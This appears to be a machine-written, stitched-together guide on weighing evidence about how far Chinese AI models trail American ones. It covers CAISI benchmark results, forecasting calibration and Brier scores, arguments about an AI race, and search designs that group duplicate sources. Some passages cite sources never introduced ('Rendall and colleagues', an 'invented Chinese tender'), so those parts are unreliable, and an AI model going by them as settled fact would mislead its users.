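CAISI calculates the lag in months from each model's ability and release date. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In those eight months the best US score rose by roughly 460 points, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4, 28 points either way, equals only about two weeks of progress. The margin doesn't account for the choice of tests, which made a six-month difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's.

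### A gap measured to the wrong model

Live in the Future opens with a different number, a gap of 261 points between V4 Pro and the best American model. In CAISI's table, 261 points is the gap between GPT-5.5, at 1260, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 999.

The blog probably did not take its scores from an earlier version of CAISI's page, which was updated the day after it was published. The blog lists nine test scores for DeepSeek, and eight of them exactly match the scores CAISI's current page gives for Opus 4.6. The exception is ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where the blog has DeepSeek's true score of 46%. CAISI's table has four columns of models, with Opus in the third. The ARC-AGI-2 row has no score for the second model, so the third number in that row is DeepSeek's. Copying the third number from every row would therefore produce exactly the blog's list.

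The blog also found the 800 figure and explained it as DeepSeek's score at a lower reasoning setting, but CAISI lists only one setting for DeepSeek. The blog also gives GPT-5.5 an input price of $1.74 per million tokens, which is V4 Pro's price in CAISI's report.

These mistakes undercut the blog's own argument that DeepSeek was further behind than people thought, so they look like carelessness. A reader who checked only for slant would have missed them. They are also a reason to take Stanford's 2.7% from the AI Index itself rather than from this page.

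### Why a few percent can mean many months

Under CAISI's formula, a large difference in ability can produce a small difference in scores. The table applies the same 460-point difference in ability to tasks of varying difficulty.

| DeepSeek V4's chance of solving the task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 48 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |

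The two models would score almost the same on a test made mostly of easy tasks. Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so the models' average scores usually differ by less than the largest figures in the table. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and V4 scored 96%, which is a gap of only three points but means V4 failed four times as often.

Scores also rise slowly near the top of a test's range, so a small gap in scores can mean a long lag. If the best American score rises by half a point a month, a Chinese model three points behind is six months behind. Where American models are improving quickly, a large gap can mean a short lag. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, an American model from six months earlier, but similar in cyber to Opus 4.6, from only four months earlier. Yet GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks,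 against 41% for GPT-5.5.

Nobody can convert Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% into months without knowing which tests it used and how fast scores on them were rising. ChinaTechNews mentions LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, but doesn't say that the June figure of 6% comes from it. Neither ChinaTechNews nor China Daily says whether the percentages are differences in points or proportions of the American score. ChinaTechNews gives the starting point as an average gap of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, while China Daily, a state newspaper, gives it as 15% "earlier this year", which makes the later narrowing look steeper.

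China Daily then quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months. This is an expert's opinion, and the article gives no measurement to support it. A model shouldn't treat it as confirmation of the 3% figure, which measures something else.

How an evaluator runs a test can also change scores by more than 3%. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told GLM-5.2 how to lay out its answer. Without that prompt, GLM's scores were 5% to 10% lower. CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in setup. Scores from two evaluators may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

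### Which tests and which models

Z.ai, like DeepSeek, rated its model more highly than CAISI did. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private coding test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language.

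Evaluators keep tests private because developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, which inflates their models' scores. But outsiders can't check private tests for faulty tasks, and a sceptic could reasonably suspect that CAISI's private tests produced the long lag.

CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, which answers part of this objection. That commitment rules out dropping the tests on which DeepSeek did well, but it doesn't show that the original selection was balanced or that PortBench has no errors. CAISI's page also includes a chart that shows only tests on which V4 lagged. The eight-month estimate rests on the whole set, but a reader who saw only the chart would underrate V4. Live in the Future describes that chart as the full set.

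The individual scores answer the sceptic better. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench and by 33 on the ARC-AGI-2 questions, which the ARC Prize Foundation keeps largely private. But the widest gap, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles that CAISI built and describes as public. V4's score on it is an estimate from a sample of the tasks, so that gap is less certain than the other two. GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, which is also public and comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Private tests may have increased the measured lag, but they can't account for all of it.

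The weighting is harder to defend. CAISI gave the five subjects equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test in its May results, so that one test may have counted for as much as three mathematics tests on which V4 came close to GPT-5.5. CAISI's July results for GLM-5.2 included no abstract reasoning test. The lag seems to have fallen from eight months to six between the two reports, but this doesn't show that China caught up by two months, because the later report left out one of the tests on which DeepSeek did worst.

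The measured gap also depends on which models represent each country. In the spring, the choice among Chinese models made little difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that models from Moonshot and Zhipu performed about as well as V4 on most public tests, and that the gap among Chinese companies was much narrower than the gap between the two countries. CAISI's May comparison covered publicly released models, but Michael Froman, the Council's president, points out in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026) that the leading US companies are not releasing their most advanced ones. The lag between the best systems inside each country's laboratories could therefore be longer than eight months, or shorter if Chinese companies are also holding back stronger models.

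Articles about the gap often include figures that don't measure models' ability. China Daily reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, but people may prefer a model because it is cheap. Just Security relays a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. Computing power helps a country build better models, but it doesn't measure how good its current models are. Just Security also puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months, which is close to CAISI's estimate but confirms it only if the two rest on different tests.

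### What Kimi K3 showed

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios declared that America's lead was gone. The article relied mainly on rankings from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the building of the part of a website that users see. It also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking.

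These results are impressive, but they don't support the headline. One covers only a single kind of programming. The other puts K3 ahead of a model that Anthropic had already replaced, and Axios doesn't say that K3 beat the replacement in that ranking. The body of the article makes a weaker claim than the headline. Axios writes there that K3 has caught up with models that defined the frontier "just weeks ago", which still implies a lag of a few weeks, and that the American cushion "may have collapsed". Votes are also a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks, because most voters can't tell which of two expert-level answers is right.

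A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published their tests of K3's hacking ability:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | Not given |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 | Step 11 |

K3 was well behind the best American models but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, which had come out a month earlier. It completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, although the network had no active defenders. This evidence contradicts both the claim that "China erased the lead" and any suggestion that K3 was harmless.

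The two institutes called their assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone. The assessment didn't cover mathematics, science or ordinary programming, so it can't contradict the Arena rankings, which measured something else.

The joint assessment's text also doesn't give a lag in months. In Froman's interview, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the assessment concluded that K3 was "likely closer to six months behind" in cyber. He may have taken that figure from its chart of ability over time, or from an earlier version of the page, which was last updated on 12 August, after he spoke. A model that cites the six-month figure should attribute it to McGuire. He estimated that Chinese AI as a whole was six to eight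 months behind, and he uses that estimate to argue for cutting Chinese developers off from American chips.

Headlines about a narrowing gap can also be ambiguous. The headline of ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (September 2026) ends with "China closes the technology gap with the US". "Closes" could mean that the gap is shrinking or that it no longer exists. If a language model shortens this to "China has closed the gap", its summary makes the stronger claim without any evidence for it.

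### Where "up to nine months" came from

In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), on the technology site Tom's Hardware, warned in its headline that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". Someone who had read about a 3% gap in October might conclude that China had suddenly fallen another half a year behind.

The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, had published the figure a day earlier with more context. Its article was about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have been getting better at blocking this. According to the article, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally in October that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation. That had not yet happened, so the nine months was a conditional forecast by one company's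 researchers. Ahmed's headline kept the "may" but dropped the condition and applied the figure to Chinese models in general.

The News International doesn't say who told it about the estimate. On the same day, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported some of the same details about Z.ai's delayed model, GLM-5.5, and credited people familiar with the matter. The News International published its page more than two hours earlier, so it can't have copied that article, but both may draw on the same earlier report. Another possible source is The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, also from November. Its topic tags include DeepSeek and distillation, but the nine-month figure isn't in the free opening, and the rest is behind a paywall. The figure can therefore be traced only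 to an unsourced account of an internal estimate.

The Business Times also reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power abroad. This is a forecast of one company's release schedule, which a careless summary could misreport as a forecast that China will be a year behind.

The forecast is still useful for a different question. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that anyone deciding whether American companies could safely slow down needs to know what the gap would be if they did. Part of Chinese models' ability comes from American sources, including distillation and smuggled chips, so today's lag doesn't measure that gap. DeepSeek's researchers were estimating what would happen without one of those sources. A model should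 therefore check whether the user is asking about today's gap or the gap after a policy change, because the best evidence differs.

### An answer for December 2026

Asked how far Chinese AI is behind American AI, a model could write:

The best publicly released American models are still ahead, probably by several months. CAISI, a US government body, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July it found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched an American model six months older, but the tests had changed, so this doesn't show that the gap narrowed. The gap varies by task, with Chinese models nearly matching American ones on mathematics tests but doing much worse at hacking. Bloomberg Intelligence reportedly put the overall difference in scores at about 3% in October, which is compatible with a lag of months. These measurements predate the newest models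 from both countries. The "nine months" in November headlines was a conditional forecast.

The answer starts with the direction of the gap because the evidence for that is strongest. DeepSeek is behind even by its own figures. The answer uses "several months" because estimates range from two to eight months depending on the tests, and an exact number would overstate how closely they agree. It specifies "publicly released" because nobody outside the companies can compare their internal models.

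CAISI gets the most space because it published its method and fixed its tests in advance. The answer identifies it as a government body so that readers can take its interest into account. The six-month figure comes from subtracting release dates, so the answer presents it as what the results showed, not as CAISI's estimate of the lag. The answer also warns that the tests changed, because otherwise most readers would see eight months and then six and infer a trend.

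Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure is included because a user is likely to come across it and think it contradicts the eight-month figure. The word "reportedly" signals that the 3% came secondhand, through China Daily. A model that had read Bloomberg's own report could drop the word and name the tests.

The sentence about newer models matters more each month. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, and American companies have replaced GPT-5.5, the top scorer in CAISI's May table. The nine-month figure gets one short sentence because it was the most recent in the news, and a user who had seen it might otherwise think the answer was out of date.

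The answer leaves out the Axios headline, which its own article didn't support, and Stanford's 2.7%, which would need checking against the AI Index. It also leaves out the two-month figure for DeepSeek, which adds too little to justify explaining that CAISI derived it from tests DeepSeek selected. If the user asked specifically about DeepSeek's claims, the answer would include that figure and the three to six months the company reportedly gave.

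## Stating forecasts and disputed strategic judgements

The "nine months" in November's headlines was a forecast, so no document can yet show whether it was right. Many questions about AI rivalry call for forecasts, or for judgements that informed people dispute. A model can still answer them precisely if it first works out why the answer is uncertain.

### Missing facts, open futures and disputed words

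Some facts exist but aren't public. Someone in Beijing knows whether the government has reserved chips for a secret AGI project, while outsiders don't, though they could find out from a leaked budget. On such questions, an answer should describe what evidence exists and what is missing.

Other questions are about the future. Nobody knows which country's models will lead in 2030, not even the people who will build them, so the useful answer is a probability.

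People who agree on the facts can also disagree because they use a word differently or want different things. Two analysts might accept the same figures for Chinese spending but disagree about whether it amounts to a "race", or about how much risk of a catastrophic accident is worth accepting to stay ahead. More evidence won't settle either disagreement. An answer should define the disputed word or name the conflicting values, and should not give a probability.

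The sentence "There is a 60% chance that America and China are in an AI race" mixes uncertainty about hidden plans, future decisions and the meaning of "race", so a reader can't tell which of these the other 40% refers to.

Some disputes that sound ideological are disagreements about what will happen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* compares people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world with people who expect superintelligence to wipe out or permanently disempower humanity. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance, but they make different technical forecasts about whether its operators will be able to control it.

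### Words that hide a number

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the office that wrote it, later told a State Department official that he had meant about a 65 percent chance. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

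Kent told this story in a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability", and proposed tying each word to a range of numbers. US intelligence agencies now do so under ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
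| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands help only readers who know them. British intelligence has its own scale, on which "realistic possibility" means roughly 40% to 50%, though many people would use that phrase for a chance of one in ten. A model should therefore give the percentage range beside the word, as in "likely (55–80%)".

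Readers can misunderstand even a defined term if they miss what it applies to. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) use the British scale to judge how AI and smaller wars might affect catastrophic risks. They warn that "highly likely" in their paper describes the direction of a change, not its size. A headline writer could easily report "attack highly likely" when the paper means that a development is highly likely to raise the chance of an attack, perhaps only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

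ICD 203 also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. For example, anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An outsider might put the chance of a secret Chinese AGI programme at 10% but have low confidence in that estimate, because such a programme would leave few traces. The directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to take "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is nearly certain.

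Readers can also use the stated confidence to judge how far new evidence might move an estimate. One good document should barely change a high-confidence estimate, but it could raise a low-confidence one from 10% to 30%.

### What a bad forecast costs

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single outcome can't show that 70% was wrong.

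The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event really has a 60% chance. A forecaster who says 90% pays 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't:

0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

Saying 60% costs 0.24 on average. No other number does better, because the expected cost of saying *p* when the true chance is *q* works out as

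q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The event's true probability fixes the first part of the expected Brier score. The forecaster controls only the second, which is the squared gap between the stated and true probabilities. If the true chance is 60%, exaggerating it to 90% adds 0.09 to the score, while retreating to 50% adds just 0.01. Caution therefore does little harm when the true chance is near even, but retreating to 50% adds 0.16 when the true chance is 90%.

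Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose half the events in a set of questions have a 90% chance of happening and the other half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who gives each event its correct probability has an expected Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), while one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first separates likely events from unlikely ones. Statisticians call this ability resolution.

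For the same reason, a score means little without a baseline. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) compared models with a forecaster that answers every question with the same probability, the overall share of events that happened. That forecaster scored about 0.216 on their questions, where lower is better. Four Claude models working without search did only modestly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192.

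### How well models forecast world events

In 2025, skilled human forecasters were clearly more accurate than language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports results from ForecastBench, a test of yes-or-no questions about the future. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, had a Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better. GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample, scored 0.101.

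The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a separate contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. On a question that resolves Yes, the AI team's score is

100 × ln(AI team's probability of Yes / professionals' probability of Yes)

so zero is a draw and a negative score favours the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20. On a single yes-or-no question, that is like giving the true outcome 45% when the professionals gave it 55%. In spring 2026 the average was −1.25, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the summer. Neither of the 2026 scores is statistically distinguishable from a draw.

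Results on ForecastBench moved the same way. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, but its objection is sound, and the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. The Metaculus contest avoids much of this problem because its professionals forecast the same questions as the AI systems in the same season and could read each other's reasoning. The best AI systems of late 2026 are roughly as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

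Not every chatbot forecasts as well as a superforecaster. Wilson combined all 274 AI entrants into one team, which scored −12. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

Some of the accuracy may also come from copying prediction-market prices. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, no entrant on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price it was given. Quoting a market price is a good way to answer a question that has a market, but most questions about a rival state's strategy don't have one.

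The evidence on geopolitics is thin. Only 34 of the questions on which Li and colleagues tested the models' foresight were geopolitical. Claude Opus 4.1 scored an excellent 0.102 on them and its successor, Opus 4.6, a poor 0.229, but this reversal is probably due more to the small number of questions than to the models. The Metaculus questions cover more than geopolitics, ranging from petrol prices to elections. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) gives an informed opinion that models are now close to the best humans on social and political questions, though he wrote in 2025 that they couldn't compete. He also works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

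*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) gives another reason to distrust some of the more impressive results in this field. A model tested on past events may already know the outcomes, and telling it to pretend otherwise doesn't reliably work.

These contests score only the number a system submits, so they don't test whether its wording matches that number. A model could submit 35% to a tournament but use "could well happen" for the same event when answering a user. The simplest safeguard is to choose the number first, take the matching term from a fixed scale and print both.

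### Are the United States and China racing?

People disagree about whether the United States and China are racing to build AGI for lasting dominance. Few dispute that American and Chinese companies compete to build better models, or that both governments want to lead.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls that version a "dangerous fiction", and Transformer's history, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, sets out the evidence. China's main AI blueprint doesn't mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan promises only to "explore" paths to it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the blueprint reflects a party focused on what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. Transformer considers pooling the country's computing power necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI, and the government has made no concerted move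 to do so. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The policy documents are the strongest evidence in this case, because a government that wanted its ministries and provinces to pursue AGI would normally have to tell them so. The spending figures are weaker evidence, because low spending may reflect what Chinese labs can afford rather than what they want. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that these labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for them. The point about pooled computing power applies only to a state-run project, and a country can also race through its private companies, as America largely does.

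Official arguments that the rivalry is real go back further. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. China had published its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and its best models are now only months behind, so the commission was right to treat it as a serious competitor, though this isn't evidence of a sprint to AGI.

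Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei base their arguments mainly on what is at stake. As *The three main doctrines* reconstructs their reasoning, AI systems will at some point do most AI research themselves. Whoever reaches that point first would then improve faster than anyone else, so a small lead would grow. The leader would use that lead to build weapons and defences that could overwhelm even a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and Amodei wrote that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

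Neither argument requires China to be racing already. Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised, so he treated mobilisation as still to come. Sheehan's account of China's present policy and Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes could both be right. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh grants that AI might one day let a leader lock in its advantage.

The argument from the stakes depends on four steps leading to dominance: AI research speeds itself up, the lead then grows, the lead turns into military superiority, and the leader keeps control of its own systems. Someone who gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all four at 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Rendall and colleagues cite objections to some of the steps. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence,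 and other analysts expect spies to erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues also think the first step may already have begun, given how much AI engineers now rely on AI.

| Claim | Main evidence for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| China's government is not sprinting to AGI | Published plans; no pooling of chips | A plan with a deadline and budget for AGI, or an order giving one project the country's best chips |
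| China is a serious rival in AI | The 2030 goal; models only months behind | A lag that grows for several years, even when Chinese companies can get chips |
| A short lead could become lasting dominance | The expected speed-up when AI does AI research | AI doing most of the research while followers still catch up within months |

The narrative can also change the facts it describes. Werner argued in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) that Chinese leaders would have reason to speed up or to disrupt their rival if they came to believe American companies' talk of permanent dominance. This was a prediction, and the support for it is only anecdotal. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that America's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. Still, Werner's argument is a good reason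 to date any judgement about Chinese intentions. A summary of Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China isn't yet bent on racing should keep the "yet" and say that the judgement dates from October 2026.

Asked whether the two countries are racing to AGI, a model could write:

American and Chinese companies are competing to build better AI, and the US government describes this as a race for global dominance. China's published plans focus on spreading AI through the economy and contain little about AGI, though several Chinese companies want to build it. As of late 2026, public evidence doesn't show that China's government is rushing to build AGI first. A secret effort is possible and would be hard to detect. Experts disagree about whether the first country to build AGI would dominate the others.

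### Turning a headline into a forecast

Tom's Hardware warned in its headline that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". No outcome could prove this wrong, because "up to nine" covers any shorter lag and "may" allows for a longer one. The headline also doesn't specify how the lag is measured. CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek was already eight months behind, so a nine-month lag would be little change.

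A usable forecast needs an event that someone can check by a certain date. For example, a forecast could be that by 30 June 2027, CAISI or its successor will publish an evaluation in which the best Chinese model tested only matches an American model at least nine months older. If no evaluation appears, the forecast is void. Careful wording makes void forecasts less common but doesn't eliminate them. Metaculus had to annul 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament.

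Metaculus tells the AI systems it runs to work out a probability by writing down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be No, and one way it could turn out to be Yes. It also tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This is sound advice for anyone who reads headlines, which mostly predict change. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No.

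Just under seven months remain. In CAISI's two reports this year, Chinese models matched American ones about eight and six months older, so the forecast would narrowly resolve No if nothing changed. A strong new Chinese release would keep it at No. The most likely path to Yes is that Chinese developers lose all access to distillation, a scenario DeepSeek's researchers reportedly described.

The condition matters a great deal to the final number. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model gives a complete loss of distillation a 30% chance, and puts the chance of a nine-month lag at 60% if it happens and 20% if it doesn't:

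0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32

A headline that drops the condition presents the 60% case as the whole story. The answer could read:

It is possible but unlikely (20–45%) that Chinese models will lag American ones by nine months or more by mid-2027, as measured by the US government's AI testing body. The main thing that would change this forecast is a complete block by American companies on Chinese developers training on their models' answers, which would make such a lag more likely than not. Confidence is low because the testing body has published only two such comparisons this year, and they used different tests.

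The range is wide because the inputs are guesses. Without the range, 32% would look like a measurement. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the things AI systems haven't yet shown they can do well, which is another reason for the low confidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026 if the trend continued, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, four months before the central date and well inside the range. Readers could check the forecast because it named the test, the date and the condition.

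### False balance and empty hedging

A model trained to avoid alarm can make a less obvious mistake, false balance, by presenting two claims as equally supported when they aren't. For example, it might write "Some say China launched an AGI Manhattan Project in 2017, while others dispute it" without mentioning that US officials looked for the project and found no evidence of it. Experts do disagree about whether China is racing, but anyone can check whether its AI blueprint mentions AGI by reading it. When part of a dispute has a documented answer, the model should give that answer and say "experts disagree" only about the rest.

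False balance also favours whichever side makes the wilder claim. If one commentator expects China to be two years ahead by 2028 and CAISI's tests put it several months behind, the midpoint isn't a sensible estimate.

The other fault is hedging a claim so heavily that it can't be wrong. "China could potentially overtake the United States in some areas, though much remains uncertain" is true whether the probability is 1% or 99%. The model can test a sentence by asking what would have to happen for it to be wrong. If nothing could make it wrong, the model should add a number or a date, narrow the claim, or delete the sentence.

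Models may keep hedging after news has settled a question. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites research in which models revised their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, in response to new evidence. An assistant with that habit would still say "the situation is evolving" after a regulation had taken effect.

Confident forecasts should be scored the same way as cautious ones. Good Judgment advertises that its superforecasters put the chance of a US interest-rate cut in September 2025 at 100%, while an AI system's forecast fluctuated below 90%. The cut happened, but under the Brier score, a forecast of 100% beats one of 90% on average only if the true chance is above 95%, and one success can't show that it was. ICD 203's probability scale sensibly stops at 99%.

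### When an unlikely danger belongs near the top

Ordering an answer by probability alone would bury some of the most important warnings. Kempkey and colleagues estimate the danger of catastrophic terrorism with a standard formula:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The same idea applies to a policy with two possible bad results. If it has a 60% chance of causing a trade dispute that costs $10 billion and a 2% chance of causing a war that costs $5 trillion, the expected costs are $6 billion and $100 billion. An answer that covered only the trade dispute would leave out most of the expected cost.

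Multiplying probability by harm can also be abused, because a writer can make any fantasy rank first by imagining a large enough harm. A severe warning therefore needs a mechanism with some evidence behind it. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could lead states to hand decisions about nuclear launches to machines. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system for automating a launch as a precedent, and note that several governments have given assurances that they won't do this. A model doesn't need to mention this risk when asked which country has the better coding model, but when asked about the dangers of an AI race, it should put the risk near the start of its answer, with the precedent, the assurances and a plain statement that nuclear war in any given year is very unlikely.

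A model should state a danger and its probability in the same sentence, because readers may not reach a qualification three paragraphs later. Sometimes no honest number is available. Kempkey and colleagues decline to estimate the chance that smaller wars will lead to a loss of control over AI, because a figure would be falsely precise. They discuss how plausible each step is instead. In such cases, a model can say that nobody has a reliable estimate, explain how the harm would come about, and name an early sign of it. Toning down the warning to seem calm would misstate the evidence as much as an alarmist headline does.

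## Building these habits into prompts, search and training

A reader checking one answer by hand can trace its claims, compare its measurements and put numbers on its forecasts. Few people will do that for every question, so developers have to build some of these checks into the system. They can change the model's instructions, the pages its search returns, or its training.

### Instructions in the prompt

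The easiest change is to put a paragraph in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The paragraph adds a few dozen words to each request, and a developer can rewrite it the same day if it fails.

Schuster and colleagues tried this on the repeated tables that had made their models switch from favouring a government agency to favouring a social media user. They told the models to identify which sources supported each answer, assess the credibility of those sources, and ignore repetition. This generally moved the models back towards the preferences they had shown without repetition, but only the largest Llama returned to its original ranking fully. A shorter instruction that mentioned credibility but not repetition worked slightly less well.

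The experiment may understate how well such instructions work, because the models had to answer with a single letter and could not list and assess the sources first. A current model that reasons before it answers might follow the same instructions more fully.

Specific findings seem to work better than general advice. When Jiao and colleagues told their most credulous model that a claim rested on one weak source, it stopped presenting such claims as established. The prompt is therefore a good place for the result of a check that the system has already made. For questions about AI rivalry, a developer could start from an instruction like this and test it:

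The model should group the pages by where each one got the claim and count each group once. If the original document is missing, the model should search for it in the language it was written in. It should also give a percentage range with every forecast.

### Grouping pages by origin

A search system can also do the grouping itself, before the model reads anything:

1. Compare the pages' text, links and agency credits, and group the pages that share an origin.
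2. If the origin isn't among the results, search for it.
3. Give the model one entry per group, with the fullest version of the text and the names of the other outlets that carried it.
4. Label each entry with its date, the kind of source it is and what it adds.

For the invented Chinese tender, the model would then receive three entries instead of seven similar pages:

| Entry | Pages | Label |
|---|---|---|
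| Procurement notice | 1 | Primary source, in Chinese; records what the institute asked for |
| Technology site's story | 6 | Derivative; based on a translated summary of the notice |
| Column | 1 | Commentary; gives no evidence of secrecy or for its one-year deadline |

The first row exists only because of the second step, since the original search missed the notice.

The closest evidence for grouping comes from Schuster and colleagues, whose models still preferred the government agency when two agreeing users shared a single table. The researchers knew which tables were copies, but a search system has to identify the copies itself, and text matching misses reworded stories. A language model could compare the pages' content instead, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, and fourteen pages already require 91.

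Grouping is safer than deleting duplicates, because some pages that look like copies are real corroboration. A program that deleted repeated figures could discard CAISI's rerun of DeepSeek's science test, which was a rare outside check on a Chinese developer's claims. Two newspapers may also print the same sentence because both sent a reporter to a minister's speech. Their agreement is good evidence that the minister said it, though not that it was true. Schuster and colleagues warn that realistic systems should not remove duplicates without considering their sources. If each entry keeps every outlet's name and link, the model can separate pages that the program grouped by mistake.

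### Labels that mark credibility

Grouping stops copies from piling up but doesn't tell the model which group to believe. An early attempt to do that was credibility-aware generation, which Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, built by marking every retrieved page as high, medium or low in credibility. If those levels count as 3, 2 and 1, the rule is

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S)

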